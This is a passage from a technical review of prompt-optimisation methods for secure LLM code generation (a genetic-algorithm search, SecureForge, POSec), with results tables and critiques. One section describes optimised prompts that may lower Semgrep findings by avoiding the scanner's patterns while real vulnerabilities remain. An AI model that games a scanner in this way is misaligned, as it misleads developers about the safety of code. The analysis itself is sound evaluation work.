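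The full search again produced the fewest findings per program on all five models, according to both analysers. Bandit's rate fell from 0.561 with the seeds to 0.309 on GPT-4, and from 0.723 to 0.406 on DeepSeek-Coder. The generic search was less reliable. By Bandit's count, it did slightly worse than the seeds on GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama and made almost no difference on DeepSeek-Coder.

Debug mode explains much of this result as well. On DeepSeek-Coder, Bandit's code-injection findings fell from 199 with the seeds to 6 with the full search, while its other findings totalled 239 in both cases. On GPT-4, the other findings fell from 212 to 186, or 12%. The rule against debug mode clearly carried over to new tasks, but Bandit's counts show little sign that the prompts made these two models write safer code in general.

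The search produced no specific advice about weaknesses missing from the reference tasks. None of the LLMSecEval tasks involves reading XML, a common data format, and some of Python's XML tools are open to attack through malicious files. On SecurityEval, Bandit's findings in the category that includes unsafe XML parsing rose from 44 to 51 on Gemini and from 29 to 41 on DeepSeek-Coder. Another simple rule would address this by replacing the risky tools with a safer package, `defusedxml`. The search would probably have found that rule if the 36 tasks had included XML.

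### Using a prompt on a different model

If prompts transferred well between models, a developer could run the search cheaply on an open model and use the resulting prompt with a commercial one. To test whether they do, Tony and colleagues gave each model the prompts optimised on the other four.

On GPT-4, Gemini and DeepSeek-Coder, both analysers found the fewest weaknesses with the full-search prompts optimised on the same model. Bandit gave the same result on GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. On those two models, CodeQL found the fewest with the generic prompts optimised on GPT-3.5, but the team considers the CodeLlama result an anomaly. Only 359 of 570 attempts produced valid code, and the programs averaged 9.4 lines.

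Prompts borrowed from other models were sometimes worse than the seeds. The generic prompts from CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder made GPT-4's code less secure by Bandit's count, and the full-search prompts from every other model made CodeLlama's code less secure by CodeQL's count. The team suspects that CodeLlama, a small model, had trouble following long instructions, since it always did better with borrowed generic prompts than with borrowed full-search ones.

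The feedback-guided technique may also limit transfer, because it builds the prompt from one model's mistakes. With the seed prompts, DeepSeek-Coder's programs had 232 code-injection findings and GPT-3.5's had 16. A search on GPT-3.5 was therefore much less likely to produce a warning about debug mode, the warning DeepSeek-Coder needed most. GEPA's prompts transferred better from one model to another, but on tasks unrelated to security.

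### Whether the programs still worked

LLMSecEval and SecurityEval have no functional tests, so one member of the team read 40% of the 38,005 generated programs and judged whether each was complete and did what the task asked. Among the programs that compiled, 2.86% failed this check.

With the seeds, 99% to 100% of the compiled programs passed on every model. With the full search, 98% passed on GPT-4 and Gemini, 96% on DeepSeek-Coder, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 93% on CodeLlama. The search does not seem to have improved security by making the models write empty functions, because these losses are too small to explain the main gains and the programs also became longer, from 24 to 36 lines on GPT-4.

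However, reading a program is a weaker check than running it. A reader can see that a login function is complete but miss a mistake that locks every user out. The team did not report how many programs were both working and secure.

### Against PromSec

Tony and colleagues also ran PromSec on the 114 held-out tasks with DeepSeek-Coder. They chose this model because it is free to use and their own method had performed best on it, so the choice gives their method an advantage.

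| | Seeds | Full search | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 569 of 570 | 570 of 570 | 102 of 114 |
| Bandit findings per program | 0.871 | 0.349 | 0.235 |
| CodeQL findings per program | 0.528 | 0.161 | 0.245 |
| Programs flagged by Bandit | 56% | 22% | 12% |
| Programs flagged by CodeQL | 44% | 13% | 17% |

PromSec did better by Bandit's count, as expected, since it uses Bandit to guide the rewriting of each program. CodeQL flagged 13% of the evolved prompts' programs and 17% of PromSec's (17 of 102 valid programs), but with so few programs that gap could easily be chance. PromSec also failed to produce a valid program for 12 tasks, while the evolved prompts produced one for every task.

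The difference in running time and token use is much clearer. An evolved prompt took 14 seconds and 466 tokens per task, against 2,606 seconds and 4,263 tokens for PromSec. PromSec's token figure almost exactly matches the total Nazzal and Khreishah reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may come from their paper rather than a new measurement.

The search took 32 hours on one high-end graphics processor and used 5.5 million tokens. At these rates, it would save time overall compared with PromSec after about 45 tasks and save tokens after about 1,460, not counting the training of PromSec's network. On GPT-4, the most expensive model, the search cost about €165. A developer would have to repeat the search for each new model version. A shorter search might be enough, since Gemini and CodeLlama reached their best average scores in the fourth round.

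The study does not include RCI, which did best in Tony's earlier comparison. GPT-4's programs in that comparison averaged 0.27 Bandit findings and 0.34 CodeQL findings after RCI. The averages for the evolved prompts were 0.319 and 0.276. The two experiments used overlapping but different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an evolved prompt may do about as well as RCI with one model call instead of at least three.

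## Optimising a system prompt for current models: the SecureForge experiments

The genetic-algorithm search used 36 training tasks and models that their developers have since replaced. SecureForge, which Einstein and colleagues at Stanford University released in May 2026, optimises a system prompt for newer models and generates thousands of its own training tasks for each model. The ten models tested include GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and older open models such as CodeLlama 7B. Stronger models have come out since, but these results are much closer to present practice than those for GPT-4.

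### Finding harmless requests that produce flagged code

Earlier researchers mostly used hostile prompts, or tasks written by hand to provoke one weakness. Einstein and colleagues wanted requests that an ordinary programmer might make, and they found them automatically:

1. GPT-5.4 reads an entry in MITRE's catalogue and writes a realistic Python task that uses the same library as the entry's example. For SQL injection, it might ask for a function that looks up a user by name in a database.
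2. It removes any mention of attacks or weaknesses, and adds phrases typical of professional requests, such as "ensure input is properly sanitized". A filter then catches words from the entry's title.
3. The model under test writes programs for the task, and Semgrep scans them. SecureForge keeps the task if Semgrep flags any of the programs.

This produced 500 tasks, 20 for each of the 25 entries on MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses. Einstein and colleagues used 250 tasks for training and held out the other 250 for the final test.

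The third step selects tasks that have already led to code flagged by Semgrep, so the weakness rates in this experiment are much higher than they would be for a random sample of requests. The rates also count any Semgrep finding, not just the weakness the task was meant to provoke. MITRE's list includes memory errors that Python largely prevents, so the tasks written for those entries presumably qualified because Semgrep flagged something else.

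The harmless requests produced flagged code more often than requests taken directly from MITRE's descriptions of weaknesses. Einstein and colleagues suspect that safety training guards against malicious requests but does little to prevent accidental harm.

### Multiplying the tasks with a random walk

Repeatedly paraphrasing 250 tasks would mostly yield near copies. SecureForge instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a statistical method that wanders at random from one item to the next but visits some kinds of item more often than others. At each step, GPT-5.4 turns the current task x into a different task x′ that needs the same libraries and skills. The model under test writes several programs for x′, and Semgrep's results give an estimate of p_fail(x′), the chance that a program for x′ contains a finding. The walk moves to x′ with probability

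min(1, p_fail(x′) / p_fail(x))

and otherwise stays at x.

Suppose the current task is to look up a user by name, and Semgrep flags 40% of the programs for it. If the new task is to search a product catalogue and has a 60% failure rate, the ratio is 1.5, so the walk always moves. If the new task is to count the rows in a table and has a 10% failure rate, the ratio is 0.25, so the walk moves only one time in four. In the long run, a task with a 60% failure rate should come up six times as often as one with a 10% rate. Occasional moves to easier tasks are useful because they can lead to hard tasks that the walk would not otherwise reach.

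The failure rates are rough estimates, because SecureForge stops generating programs for a task once the variance of its estimate falls below 0.015, a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A task that fails half the time needs about 15 programs to reach that precision.

The general form of the rule also accounts for how likely GPT-5.4 is to turn x into x′ and x′ back into x. Einstein and colleagues assume the two are equally likely, which is convenient but probably not quite true of a language model. The resulting mix of tasks therefore follows the intended proportions only approximately. This matters little for training, where the aim is many varied tasks that often fail. In a separate test, the random walk was up to twice as successful at finding new failing tasks as repeatedly rewording the original ones.

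SecureForge starts a walk from each of the 250 training tasks, discards the first three steps and keeps the next 32. That makes 8,000 tasks, so the published total of 80,000 probably covers all ten models.

### Optimising the prompt with Semgrep's findings

The last stage uses GEPA, which revises a prompt after a language model has read how it failed. Each program scores +1 if Semgrep finds nothing and −1 otherwise. GPT-5.4 writes the revisions, and it receives the program, the CWE numbers of the findings and the lines where they occur. Starting from a generic system prompt, the search looks for the prompt I that minimises

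Σ p_fail(I, x), summed over the training tasks x

This sum doesn't depend on whether the programs work, so an empty file scores +1. However, SecureForge gives the coding model functional tests with each task and asks it to pass them, which probably discourages empty answers.

Einstein and colleagues ran a small search, using GEPA's "light" setting. *GEPA in depth*, part of the manual for DSPy, the software they used, lists six candidate prompts for this setting and 12 and 18 for the larger ones. With so few candidates and so many tasks, the winning prompt is unlikely to have won by luck, but a longer search might have found a better one.

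### Results on the held-out tasks

Each model wrote ten programs for each of the 250 held-out tasks. With a hand-written prompt that asked for secure production code, Semgrep still flagged 23% of the programs on average. About 13% of all programs were flagged but passed their functional tests. These programs are the most worrying because a user who runs the tests sees nothing wrong.

The optimised prompts lowered the weakness rate on every model, by up to 48%. The share of programs that passed the tests stayed about the same, and rose slightly for some models. On the most capable models, the share that both passed the tests and had no findings also rose by a statistically significant amount. Serious and moderate findings fell in similar proportion, so the gain did not come only from trivial ones.

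Einstein and colleagues present most of their results as charts, but *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives numbers for three of the models. The table shows the share of test-passing programs that Semgrep flagged.

| Model | Hand-written security prompt | SecureForge prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 10.1% | 36% |
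| GPT-5.4 Mini | 21.4% | 12.4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.1% | 15.6% | 29% |

The article also gives averages of 20.1% and 11.8%, a 41% reduction. It describes these as averages over all the models, but Einstein and colleagues' chart of this comparison covers only the GPT family.

The comparison with hand-written prompts is more trustworthy than the headline figure of 48% because it uses the same tasks for every prompt. The chart behind the 48% compares the rate of findings in the task-finding stage, before optimisation, with the rate on new tasks afterwards. If the earlier rate comes from the same programs that SecureForge used to select the tasks, it is too high. Suppose Semgrep flags 5% of the programs for each of many tasks, and SecureForge writes ten programs per task and keeps the tasks with at least one finding. It would keep about 40% of the tasks, and 12.5% of their programs would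 have findings. If SecureForge wrote new programs for those tasks with the same prompt, the rate would return to about 5%. The effect is negligible for tasks that fail 40% of the time, so its size depends on how many of the selected tasks rarely fail.

Code injection (CWE-94), in which a program runs outside input as code, was one of two types of weakness that did not improve. Einstein and colleagues suspect that GEPA, in accounting for the requirement that programs pass tests, encouraged a style of code prone to it. Tony and colleagues' search nearly eliminated code-injection findings on several models, but Bandit includes Flask's debug mode in that category, so the two results do not conflict.

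The other was missing authentication (CWE-306), in which a program performs a sensitive action without checking who requested it. Einstein and colleagues point out that authentication depends on the design of the whole application, which a single file may not show. A general instruction also cannot specify who should have access.

### GEPA against MIPRO

Einstein and colleagues also optimised prompts with MIPRO, which searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. GEPA reduced vulnerabilities significantly more, probably because its reviser was given each weakness Semgrep had found and the line it was on, whereas MIPRO chooses between candidates by their scores. The experiment did not test GEPA without Semgrep's findings, so it can't separate their effect from that of GEPA's search method.

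GEPA's advantage over MIPRO does not guarantee that it produces more code that is both working and secure. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and a simpler optimiser that only selects worked examples. It used four open models and CWEval, a set of tasks with both functional and security tests. The optimisers learned from 71 tasks and were compared on 48 others. All programming-language versions of a scenario were in the same set, so no optimiser was tested on a problem it had learned from in another language.

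The optimisers' performance varied between models, and they often favoured function or security at the expense of the other. SecGent, the paper's proposed method, produced the highest rate of code that was both secure and functional on all four models. One task was to list the files in a folder. A cautious program might fail the functional test by refusing any folder outside a fixed directory, a restriction the task did not require. With SecGent, the program avoided the shell without adding this restriction.

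This is not a replication of SecureForge, whose training set was more than a hundred times larger and whose GEPA search used Semgrep's reports. The researchers had also invented a rival method, so they had no particular reason to get the best out of the optimisers. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that GEPA always improves security without loss of function.

### Were the hand-written prompts strong enough?

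SecureForge's advantage over hand-written prompts depends on how good those prompts were. Einstein and colleagues compared it with three:

- The baseline asks only for code.
- The "secure" prompt adds a reminder to write production code and to "disable any debugging traces, etc."
- The "CWE-aware" prompt also warns the model that its code will undergo "CWE static analysis" and tells it to write secure code.

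The printed "secure" prompt does not contain the word "secure". Its only concrete advice is about debugging, which helps with Flask programs but not with SQL injection. Einstein and colleagues describe the "CWE-aware" prompt as a strong rival that contains information about the weakness under test, but the printed instruction names no weakness. The software may supply that information separately, but if it does not, the prompt is just a general reminder.

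The experiment did not include RCI or Bruni and colleagues' security-aware prefix. Like the genetic-algorithm study, it had no hand-written list of rules against the most common findings. Einstein and colleagues print their hand-written prompts but not the optimised ones, so readers can't judge how much of the gain comes from a few simple rules.

Such a list might not beat a general reminder. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers now agree that prompts with advice on specific weaknesses work better than general ones. It cites a prompt by Kharma and colleagues that combined task-specific advice, universal security rules and safeguards for the programming language, and that reduced weaknesses on LLMSecEval by 94.5%. But it also cites Bruni and colleagues, whose general prefix beat a description of the exact weakness on GPT-4o-mini.

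*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites a study by Kharma and colleagues of five models and four programming languages, in which security prompts changed the types of weakness in the code but did not significantly reduce the number of weaknesses. It also cites an experiment on server programs in which a general reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not other models.

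Results from October 2026 show that a general reminder can have a large effect on current models. Wu and colleagues repeated their test of coding agents on 450 difficult tasks, adding one sentence that asked for code that met the functional requirements and had no plausible vulnerabilities. The sentence raised the secure-and-functional rate by 15 to 21 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, while the share of working programs barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not show a comparable gain.

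Most of the tasks remained insecure even with the reminder. The three models that benefited reached about 50% on memory safety, file paths and unsafe loading of stored data, but still did very badly on tasks about revealing private information or about outsiders tricking a server into contacting the wrong address.

Wu and colleagues ran security tests on the finished code, so their result does not depend on an analyser's findings. No one has tested a SecureForge prompt against their sentence on the same tasks. So far, Einstein and colleagues' results show that optimisation beats two rather weak reminders, but not how much it improves on a good one. Wu and colleagues' sentence may not be the best possible hand-written prompt either. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), which tests a single untuned security section with Claude Opus 4.8, treats its result as a lower bound for this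 reason.

### Semgrep as both reward and judge

The experiments used Semgrep to select the tasks, score the prompts during the search and evaluate the final programs. An optimised prompt could therefore score well by leading the model to avoid the patterns that Semgrep recognises while leaving other weaknesses in place. Einstein and colleagues' software can also use CodeQL, but they report only Semgrep's results. A second analyser would have been a useful check, though the genetic-algorithm study showed that two analysers can agree because of a single rule that they share.

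Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how misleading this kind of scoring can be. They tested four ways of showing an analyser's warnings to a model, on three models, and compared each of the 12 combinations with code written without this help. One of their collections, RiskyPy, has 73 Python tasks chosen because analysers flag typical solutions, much as SecureForge chose its tasks. On RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and triggered no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were judged secure by an independent judge rose significantly in only 2.

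The judge was a language model, and the measure is far from perfect. Two experienced engineers labelled 50 of the programs and agreed with each other on only 66% of them, while the judge agreed with each engineer on more than 70%. Unlike SecureForge, the methods also show the model warnings about the program it is writing, which makes it easier to remove a flagged line without fixing the problem. A general instruction learned from thousands of tasks may be less likely to cause this. Even so, the gap between 12 and 2 is a strong reason not to assume that vulnerabilities fall as much as Semgrep findings do.

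Semgrep also misses many insecure programs. On 140 tasks with security tests, Lunghi and colleagues found that 62% to 87% of working programs failed at least one security test. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs, and an optimiser guided by such tools gets no information about the rest. False positives were also common on RiskyPy, where the judge considered 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs safe.

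A later version of the SecureForge software checks Semgrep's findings for false alarms. For each program that Semgrep flags, it has a separate coding agent try to write a script that makes the program misbehave. Einstein and colleagues describe the feature on the project's page but give no results. The check can show which findings are real, but not how many vulnerabilities Semgrep missed.

### Functional tests written by a model

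GPT-5.4 also wrote the functional tests. Its instructions were to write at least two or three cases per task and to replace databases, networks and files with simulated ones. Einstein and colleagues checked 50 of the tests by hand to make sure they covered more than trivial behaviour, and claim only that the tests measure one aspect of coding ability.

Tests that use a simulated database can miss some mistakes. A test for `find_notes` might supply a fake database that returns the same two notes whatever command it receives. The version with placeholders passes, but so does a version with a spelling mistake in its SQL, or one whose query selects every user's notes. The empty version fails because it returns nothing.

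The tests can therefore rule out a large increase in empty programs but not subtler damage. Among insecure programs, there was a small, statistically insignificant shift from passing the tests to failing them. Einstein and colleagues suggest that some features are harder to implement securely, so the model makes more mistakes when it tries.

### Scanning the code and trying again

A developer can also scan each finished program and send any findings back to the model. In an appendix, Einstein and colleagues compared this approach with their optimised prompts. They had the GPT models write programs with each prompt, told the models which lines Semgrep had flagged, and asked for new versions. They repeated this until Semgrep found nothing, up to about 36 times.

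After a few retries, the optimised prompts left fewer tasks with findings than any hand-written prompt did after 30. This suggests that prompt optimisation and scanner-based retries work well together. The prompt prevents many findings at the start, and the scanner catches some of the rest with a few extra calls.

The hand-written prompts still left findings after 30 retries. If every new version had an independent 20% chance of a finding, fewer than one task in 10,000 would still have one after five retries. The remaining findings must therefore be concentrated in tasks where the model keeps making the same choice. Telling it only the line number may not help much. The optimised prompt may lead the model to a different approach from the start, but it could also lead it to leave out the difficult part, which this test would have missed because it didn't check whether the programs worked.

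Lunghi and colleagues did check this, and found that feeding warnings back often breaks programs. In their method, Steering, the analyser scans the code after every line. When it raises a warning, the software deletes the code from the flagged line onwards, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The table below shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy. The last column gives the number of tokens the model wrote, as a multiple of the number without guidance.

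| Method | Working | Working and secure | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| Repair after a full scan | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| Self-criticism without an analyser | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 |

Self-criticism, which resembles RCI, did almost as well as the methods that used an analyser, so an analyser is not needed for much of the improvement. Steering is far cheaper, although the constant scanning made it slow with this fast model. None of the methods significantly increased the amount of code that was both working and secure with either of the two older Qwen models. These models could often replace an XML tool with a safer one, but they tended to break the program when a fix required restructuring it.

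Warnings that contradicted the task caused the worst damage. In one collection, the programs were web servers that had to accept connections from other machines, and Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. Although the prompt told the models to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, they changed the setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the server would otherwise have worked. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that developers should filter out such warnings before they reach the model.

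An optimised system prompt carries the same danger. If Semgrep flagged this setting often during a search, GEPA could turn the warning into a general rule, which the model would then apply to every server it wrote. An advantage of having the advice in ordinary words is that a person could read the finished prompt and delete the rule.

### Tasks from real coding sessions

Einstein and colleagues also tried the optimised prompts on requests that SecureForge did not create, taken from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In that collection, 11% of the tasks had left new findings in the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 condensed each session into a single request, keeping what the user wanted and leaving out the original agent's solution. After removing sessions that did not involve Python, the team had 203 tasks.

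The share of programs that passed the tests and had no Semgrep findings rose by up to 13.5%, with the clearest gains on the strongest GPT models. It is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. For example, a share of 60% would rise to 73.5% if the figure means percentage points, or to about 68% if it is relative.

This is good evidence that the prompts did not merely adapt to the style of GPT-5.4's artificial tasks, but weaker evidence about real software development. The programmers in SWE-chat worked on existing projects over several exchanges, while the models in this test answered one condensed request. Extending an existing function is a different task when the model can't open the file. The evaluation again relied on Semgrep and model-written tests.

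### What a search costs

Einstein and colleagues estimate that a search costs $150 on average, based on 50 million tokens at $15 per million, but those figures multiply to $750. A cost of $150 would imply either 10 million tokens or a price of $3 per million. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the random walks, which require at least 50,000 generated programs per model under the published settings.

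Either sum is small for a company that serves many programmers, and in the same range as the €165 that Tony and colleagues' search cost on GPT-4. It is harder to justify for one developer who could add a sentence by hand. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the extra tokens that a longer system prompt adds to every later request.

Einstein and colleagues warn that a prompt optimised for one model may not make another secure, and they recommend running the software separately for each. Their experiments cover only new Python code written in a single reply. They call their weakness rates a lower bound because other languages also allow memory errors that Python prevents. The lower bound may hold for similar tasks in C, but the rate for everyday Python requests could well be lower, since every task in the main test had already led a model to write flagged code.

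## Optimised prompts judged by running the code: the POSec experiments

SecureForge used Semgrep both to score prompts and to judge the finished programs. Sivapiran (2026) describes an optimiser called POSec in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, and judges the final programs by running them. The search uses a different and much cruder score, so a prompt that merely exploits that score's rules should gain nothing in the final evaluation.

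The eight models are open, have 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, and come from the DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 families. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current models.

### The CWEval tests

The final evaluation uses *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python that cover 31 types of weakness. Each task gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a description of what the function should do, without mentioning security.

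Functional tests compare the function's results with the expected ones. Security tests attack the function and check, for example, whether a hostile input makes it run past a time limit, read memory outside an array or alter a database. For every task, Peng and colleagues also wrote a secure solution that passes all the tests and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests. These two solutions show that the task can be solved securely and that the security tests can detect the flaw.

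CWEval's combined score is func-sec@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes both kinds of test. Suppose that one prompt produces a working and secure program on 5% of attempts, and another does so on 10%. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| | One attempt | Two attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First prompt, p = 5%** | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| **Second prompt, p = 10%** | 10% | 19% | 65% |
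| **Difference in points** | 5 | 9 | 25 |

The difference grows from 5 points to 25, although neither prompt has changed. A ten-attempt score is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten programs is secure.

### How POSec finds and uses a prompt

POSec learns from the model's own successes:

1. The model attempts the tasks with the original prompt, and POSec keeps the programs that pass both the functional and the security tests.
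2. Each of these becomes a training example, together with its task, programming language and weakness type.
3. An optimiser from the DSPy software searches for a better prompt. Sivapiran tried BootstrapFewShot, which selects worked examples, as well as MIPROv2 and GEPA.

Running every program during the search would be slow, so POSec estimates security from keywords and code patterns. An answer can earn up to five points: one for security terms such as "validate" in the model's reasoning, one for a complete function, one for avoiding dangerous constructs such as `eval()`, and two for patterns associated with the right repair. If the danger is that a server contacts an address chosen by an attacker, these patterns include the words "whitelist" and "allowed". A program could presumably earn points for a variable called `allowed` that it never uses.

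POSec first generates code from the original prompt. If the program fails either kind of test, POSec tries again with the optimised prompt. For a function that reads a user-chosen file, Sivapiran shows an optimised prompt that tells the model to resolve the file's path, restrict access to allowed folders and reject paths containing `..`.

### Strengthening the prompt's influence

The second attempt also uses Selective Prompt Anchoring, which Tian and Zhang (2024) developed for programming tasks in general. Their paper, *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, found that models attend less to the prompt as they write more code. This could cause a model to stop following a security instruction halfway through a long function.

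A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score, and higher scores make a fragment more likely. Anchoring computes two scores for each fragment, one with the full prompt (f) and one with the important part of the prompt hidden (m). It then uses

adjusted score = m + ω(f − m)

The difference f − m estimates the influence of the hidden part. Setting ω to 1 leaves the score unchanged, and a higher value increases the prompt's influence. Suppose the model is writing the SQL string in `find_notes` and the prompt recommends placeholders. With invented scores and ω = 1.5:

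| Next fragment | Full prompt | Advice hidden | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a placeholder | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Join the title to the string | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The model would ordinarily favour the unsafe version slightly. After the adjustment, it favours the placeholder.

In Tian and Zhang's experiments, which did not measure security, anchoring raised the share of tasks solved at the first scored attempt by up to 12.9 percentage points and took 1.27 times as long on average.

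### Results for eight models

Sivapiran reports security gains of 8 to 10 points at two samples and 20 to 33 at ten. Those ranges fit only two of the eight models, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 33B, and they count every program that passes the security tests, even if it doesn't work. Averaging the published results over all eight models gives smaller changes, in percentage points:

| Optimiser and number of samples | Working | Passes security tests | Both |
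|---|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2, two | −7.8 | +3.7 | +2.9 |
| BootstrapFewShot, two | −7.8 | +3.4 | +2.6 |
| GEPA, two | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| MIPROv2, ten | +2.1 | +17.6 | +13.7 |
| BootstrapFewShot, ten | +1.8 | +16.5 | +12.6 |
| GEPA, ten | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

With few samples, the two effective optimisers made the models write noticeably less working code. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B with MIPROv2 had the best combined result, rising from 18.1% to 25.4% at two samples and from 41.2% to 65.5% at ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 66% on CWEval with one attempt and no security prompt, according to Santos de Moura and colleagues' figures.

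GEPA's failure is surprising, since it beat MIPRO in the SecureForge experiments. Sivapiran suggests that evolutionary search without gradients is poorly suited to this problem, but none of the three optimisers uses gradients to change the prompt. Poor feedback is a more likely reason. SecureForge gave GEPA Semgrep's findings, whereas POSec's scoring rule produces only a number between 0 and 1.

The benefit also depended on the programming language. With MIPROv2, the combined score for Python rose on all eight models, by 7.0 points on average. JavaScript also improved on all eight, but by only 3.3 points. Go improved on four and gained 0.4 points on average. The thesis labels these as ten-sample results, but they match the two-sample totals, so the label is probably wrong.

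Sivapiran examined results by weakness type, using DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and BootstrapFewShot. The original prompt failed on 69 tasks, and POSec solved 29 of them. It solved every failed task on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code ends up in a web page, and 60% of those on log injection, but none on input validation or weak encryption. With 119 tasks spread over 31 types, each of these rates is based on only a few tasks.

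Log injection lets a user forge log entries by including line breaks in a message, and the fix is simply to remove them. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that even the newest models almost always make this mistake when the prompt doesn't mention security. The log injection result suggests that a small, old model can sometimes avoid it once the prompt points it out.

POSec was less useful on tasks where the model struggled to write working code. On the tasks POSec solved, 71% of the original programs had worked, compared with 28.5% on the tasks it could not solve. One C task required a function to check that a web address belonged to an allowed domain. With POSec, the model identified the security problem but introduced memory errors, and its code still failed every security test.

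### How much the anchoring adds

Sivapiran ran DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B with the MIPROv2 prompt alone to separate its effect from that of anchoring, the other part of POSec. The prompt raised the combined score at ten samples from 41.2% to 59.7%, and adding anchoring raised it to 65.5%. The prompt therefore accounted for about three quarters of the total gain.

The contribution of anchoring is uncertain because it was measured on one model, and the ten-sample scores are not averages over repeated runs. Rerunning the baseline alone could change the result by several points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline scored 46.2% in two of the three optimiser comparisons and 49.6% in the other.

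Sivapiran describes POSec as suitable for both open and closed models, but tested only open ones. Anchoring needs the model's scores for all possible next fragments and has to hide part of the prompt inside the model. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't allow this, so their customers could use the optimised prompt but not the whole method.

### Did POSec get more attempts?

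Retrying after a failed test improves results even if the prompt stays the same. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured this on ordinary programming exercises with models including Qwen2.5-Coder, a family also used in the POSec experiments. The 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 56.6% of the exercises on the first attempt and 74.9% after up to eight retries with the original prompt.

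When Verma instead showed the model its failed program and the test output before each retry, the model solved 68.8%. This was 12.2 points better than a single attempt but 6.1 points worse than simply asking again. After seeing its failed program, the model often wrote nearly the same one. POSec avoids this particular problem because its second prompt doesn't include the failed program.

Informed retries can be worthwhile with stronger models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that repair matched or beat fresh attempts on three of four models and used fewer tokens on all four. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that repair did not always beat fresh attempts on the same budget. A fair comparison has to give the baseline as many attempts as the new method.

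Sivapiran does not state whether POSec's baseline had equal attempts. One chart calls it "Baseline Retry", which suggests that it had some form of second chance, but the thesis doesn't explain the label. The results themselves are ambiguous:

- GEPA gained almost nothing in the same procedure. If extra attempts explained most of the improvement, GEPA should have benefited too.
- Some combined scores fell, which should be impossible if POSec keeps every successful first attempt and retries only the failures. The tables may therefore compare separate runs.
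- The share of tasks with working code fell at two samples but rose slightly at ten. This could happen if the ten-sample score also counted programs written with the original prompt.

Peng and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much extra attempts could matter. With the ordinary CWEval prompt, Llama 3.1 8B produced working and secure code for 48.7% of the tasks in ten attempts and 60.3% in fifty. If each doubling of attempts adds about the same amount, twenty attempts would give about 54%. In POSec, this model's ten-sample score rose from 46.2% to 57.1% with MIPROv2 and to 60.5% with BootstrapFewShot. Doubling the attempts could therefore account for about 5 points, which is less than half of either gain.

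A security test triggers the second attempt, but in practice developers rarely have one for each function they request. Without one, they would have to use the optimised prompt every time and accept any loss of working code.

### Were the test tasks new to the prompt?

The choice of training examples is a more serious problem. Sivapiran took them from successful baseline runs on the benchmark and does not describe any held-out tasks. A program that solved a task in one of those runs could therefore appear in the prompt as a worked example when the model is evaluated on the same task.

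Removing only the identical task would not be enough, because Peng and colleagues translated many of their tasks between programming languages, and 15 of the 31 weakness types have tasks in all five languages. A solved JavaScript task could show the model how to write the Python version.

BootstrapFewShot and MIPROv2 both choose worked examples, while GEPA mainly revises instructions. Leaked answers would explain why the first two helped and GEPA did not, but so would examples that teach useful habits. In the SecGent experiment on CWEval, which avoided this overlap, the benefits of MIPROv2 and GEPA varied between models. POSec's gains show that its prompts help on the benchmark it used, but not how well they would work on new tasks.

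### What a hand-written prompt could have done

POSec also tells the model which type of weakness to avoid. CWEval supplies the type with each task, but a developer may not know it. Anyone who knows that a file-reading function risks exposing other files could write the three pieces of advice in POSec's example by hand.

Sivapiran did not compare POSec with such a prompt, or with a general reminder. Peng and colleagues tested a reminder on four other models by adding one sentence that asked for secure code without vulnerabilities. With ten samples, the combined score rose by 9.8 points on Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 1.2 to 3.8 points on the other three. The average gain of about 4 points is well below POSec's 13, but POSec had access to the weakness type and possibly to solutions to the test tasks. A fairer comparison would use a short hand-written rule for each weakness type, tested on new tasks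 with the same number of attempts.

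## Independent re-evaluations of the published defences

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, each with different tasks, models and checks. Three independent studies have since compared some of these methods under common conditions. They test whether someone else can reproduce the published result, whether the gain holds under a stricter measure, and whether it holds when the request is worded differently. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, if a method removes Bandit's findings by deleting half of every program, anyone can reproduce the low weakness rate, but a functional test will show that the programs no longer work.

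### The methods and the studies

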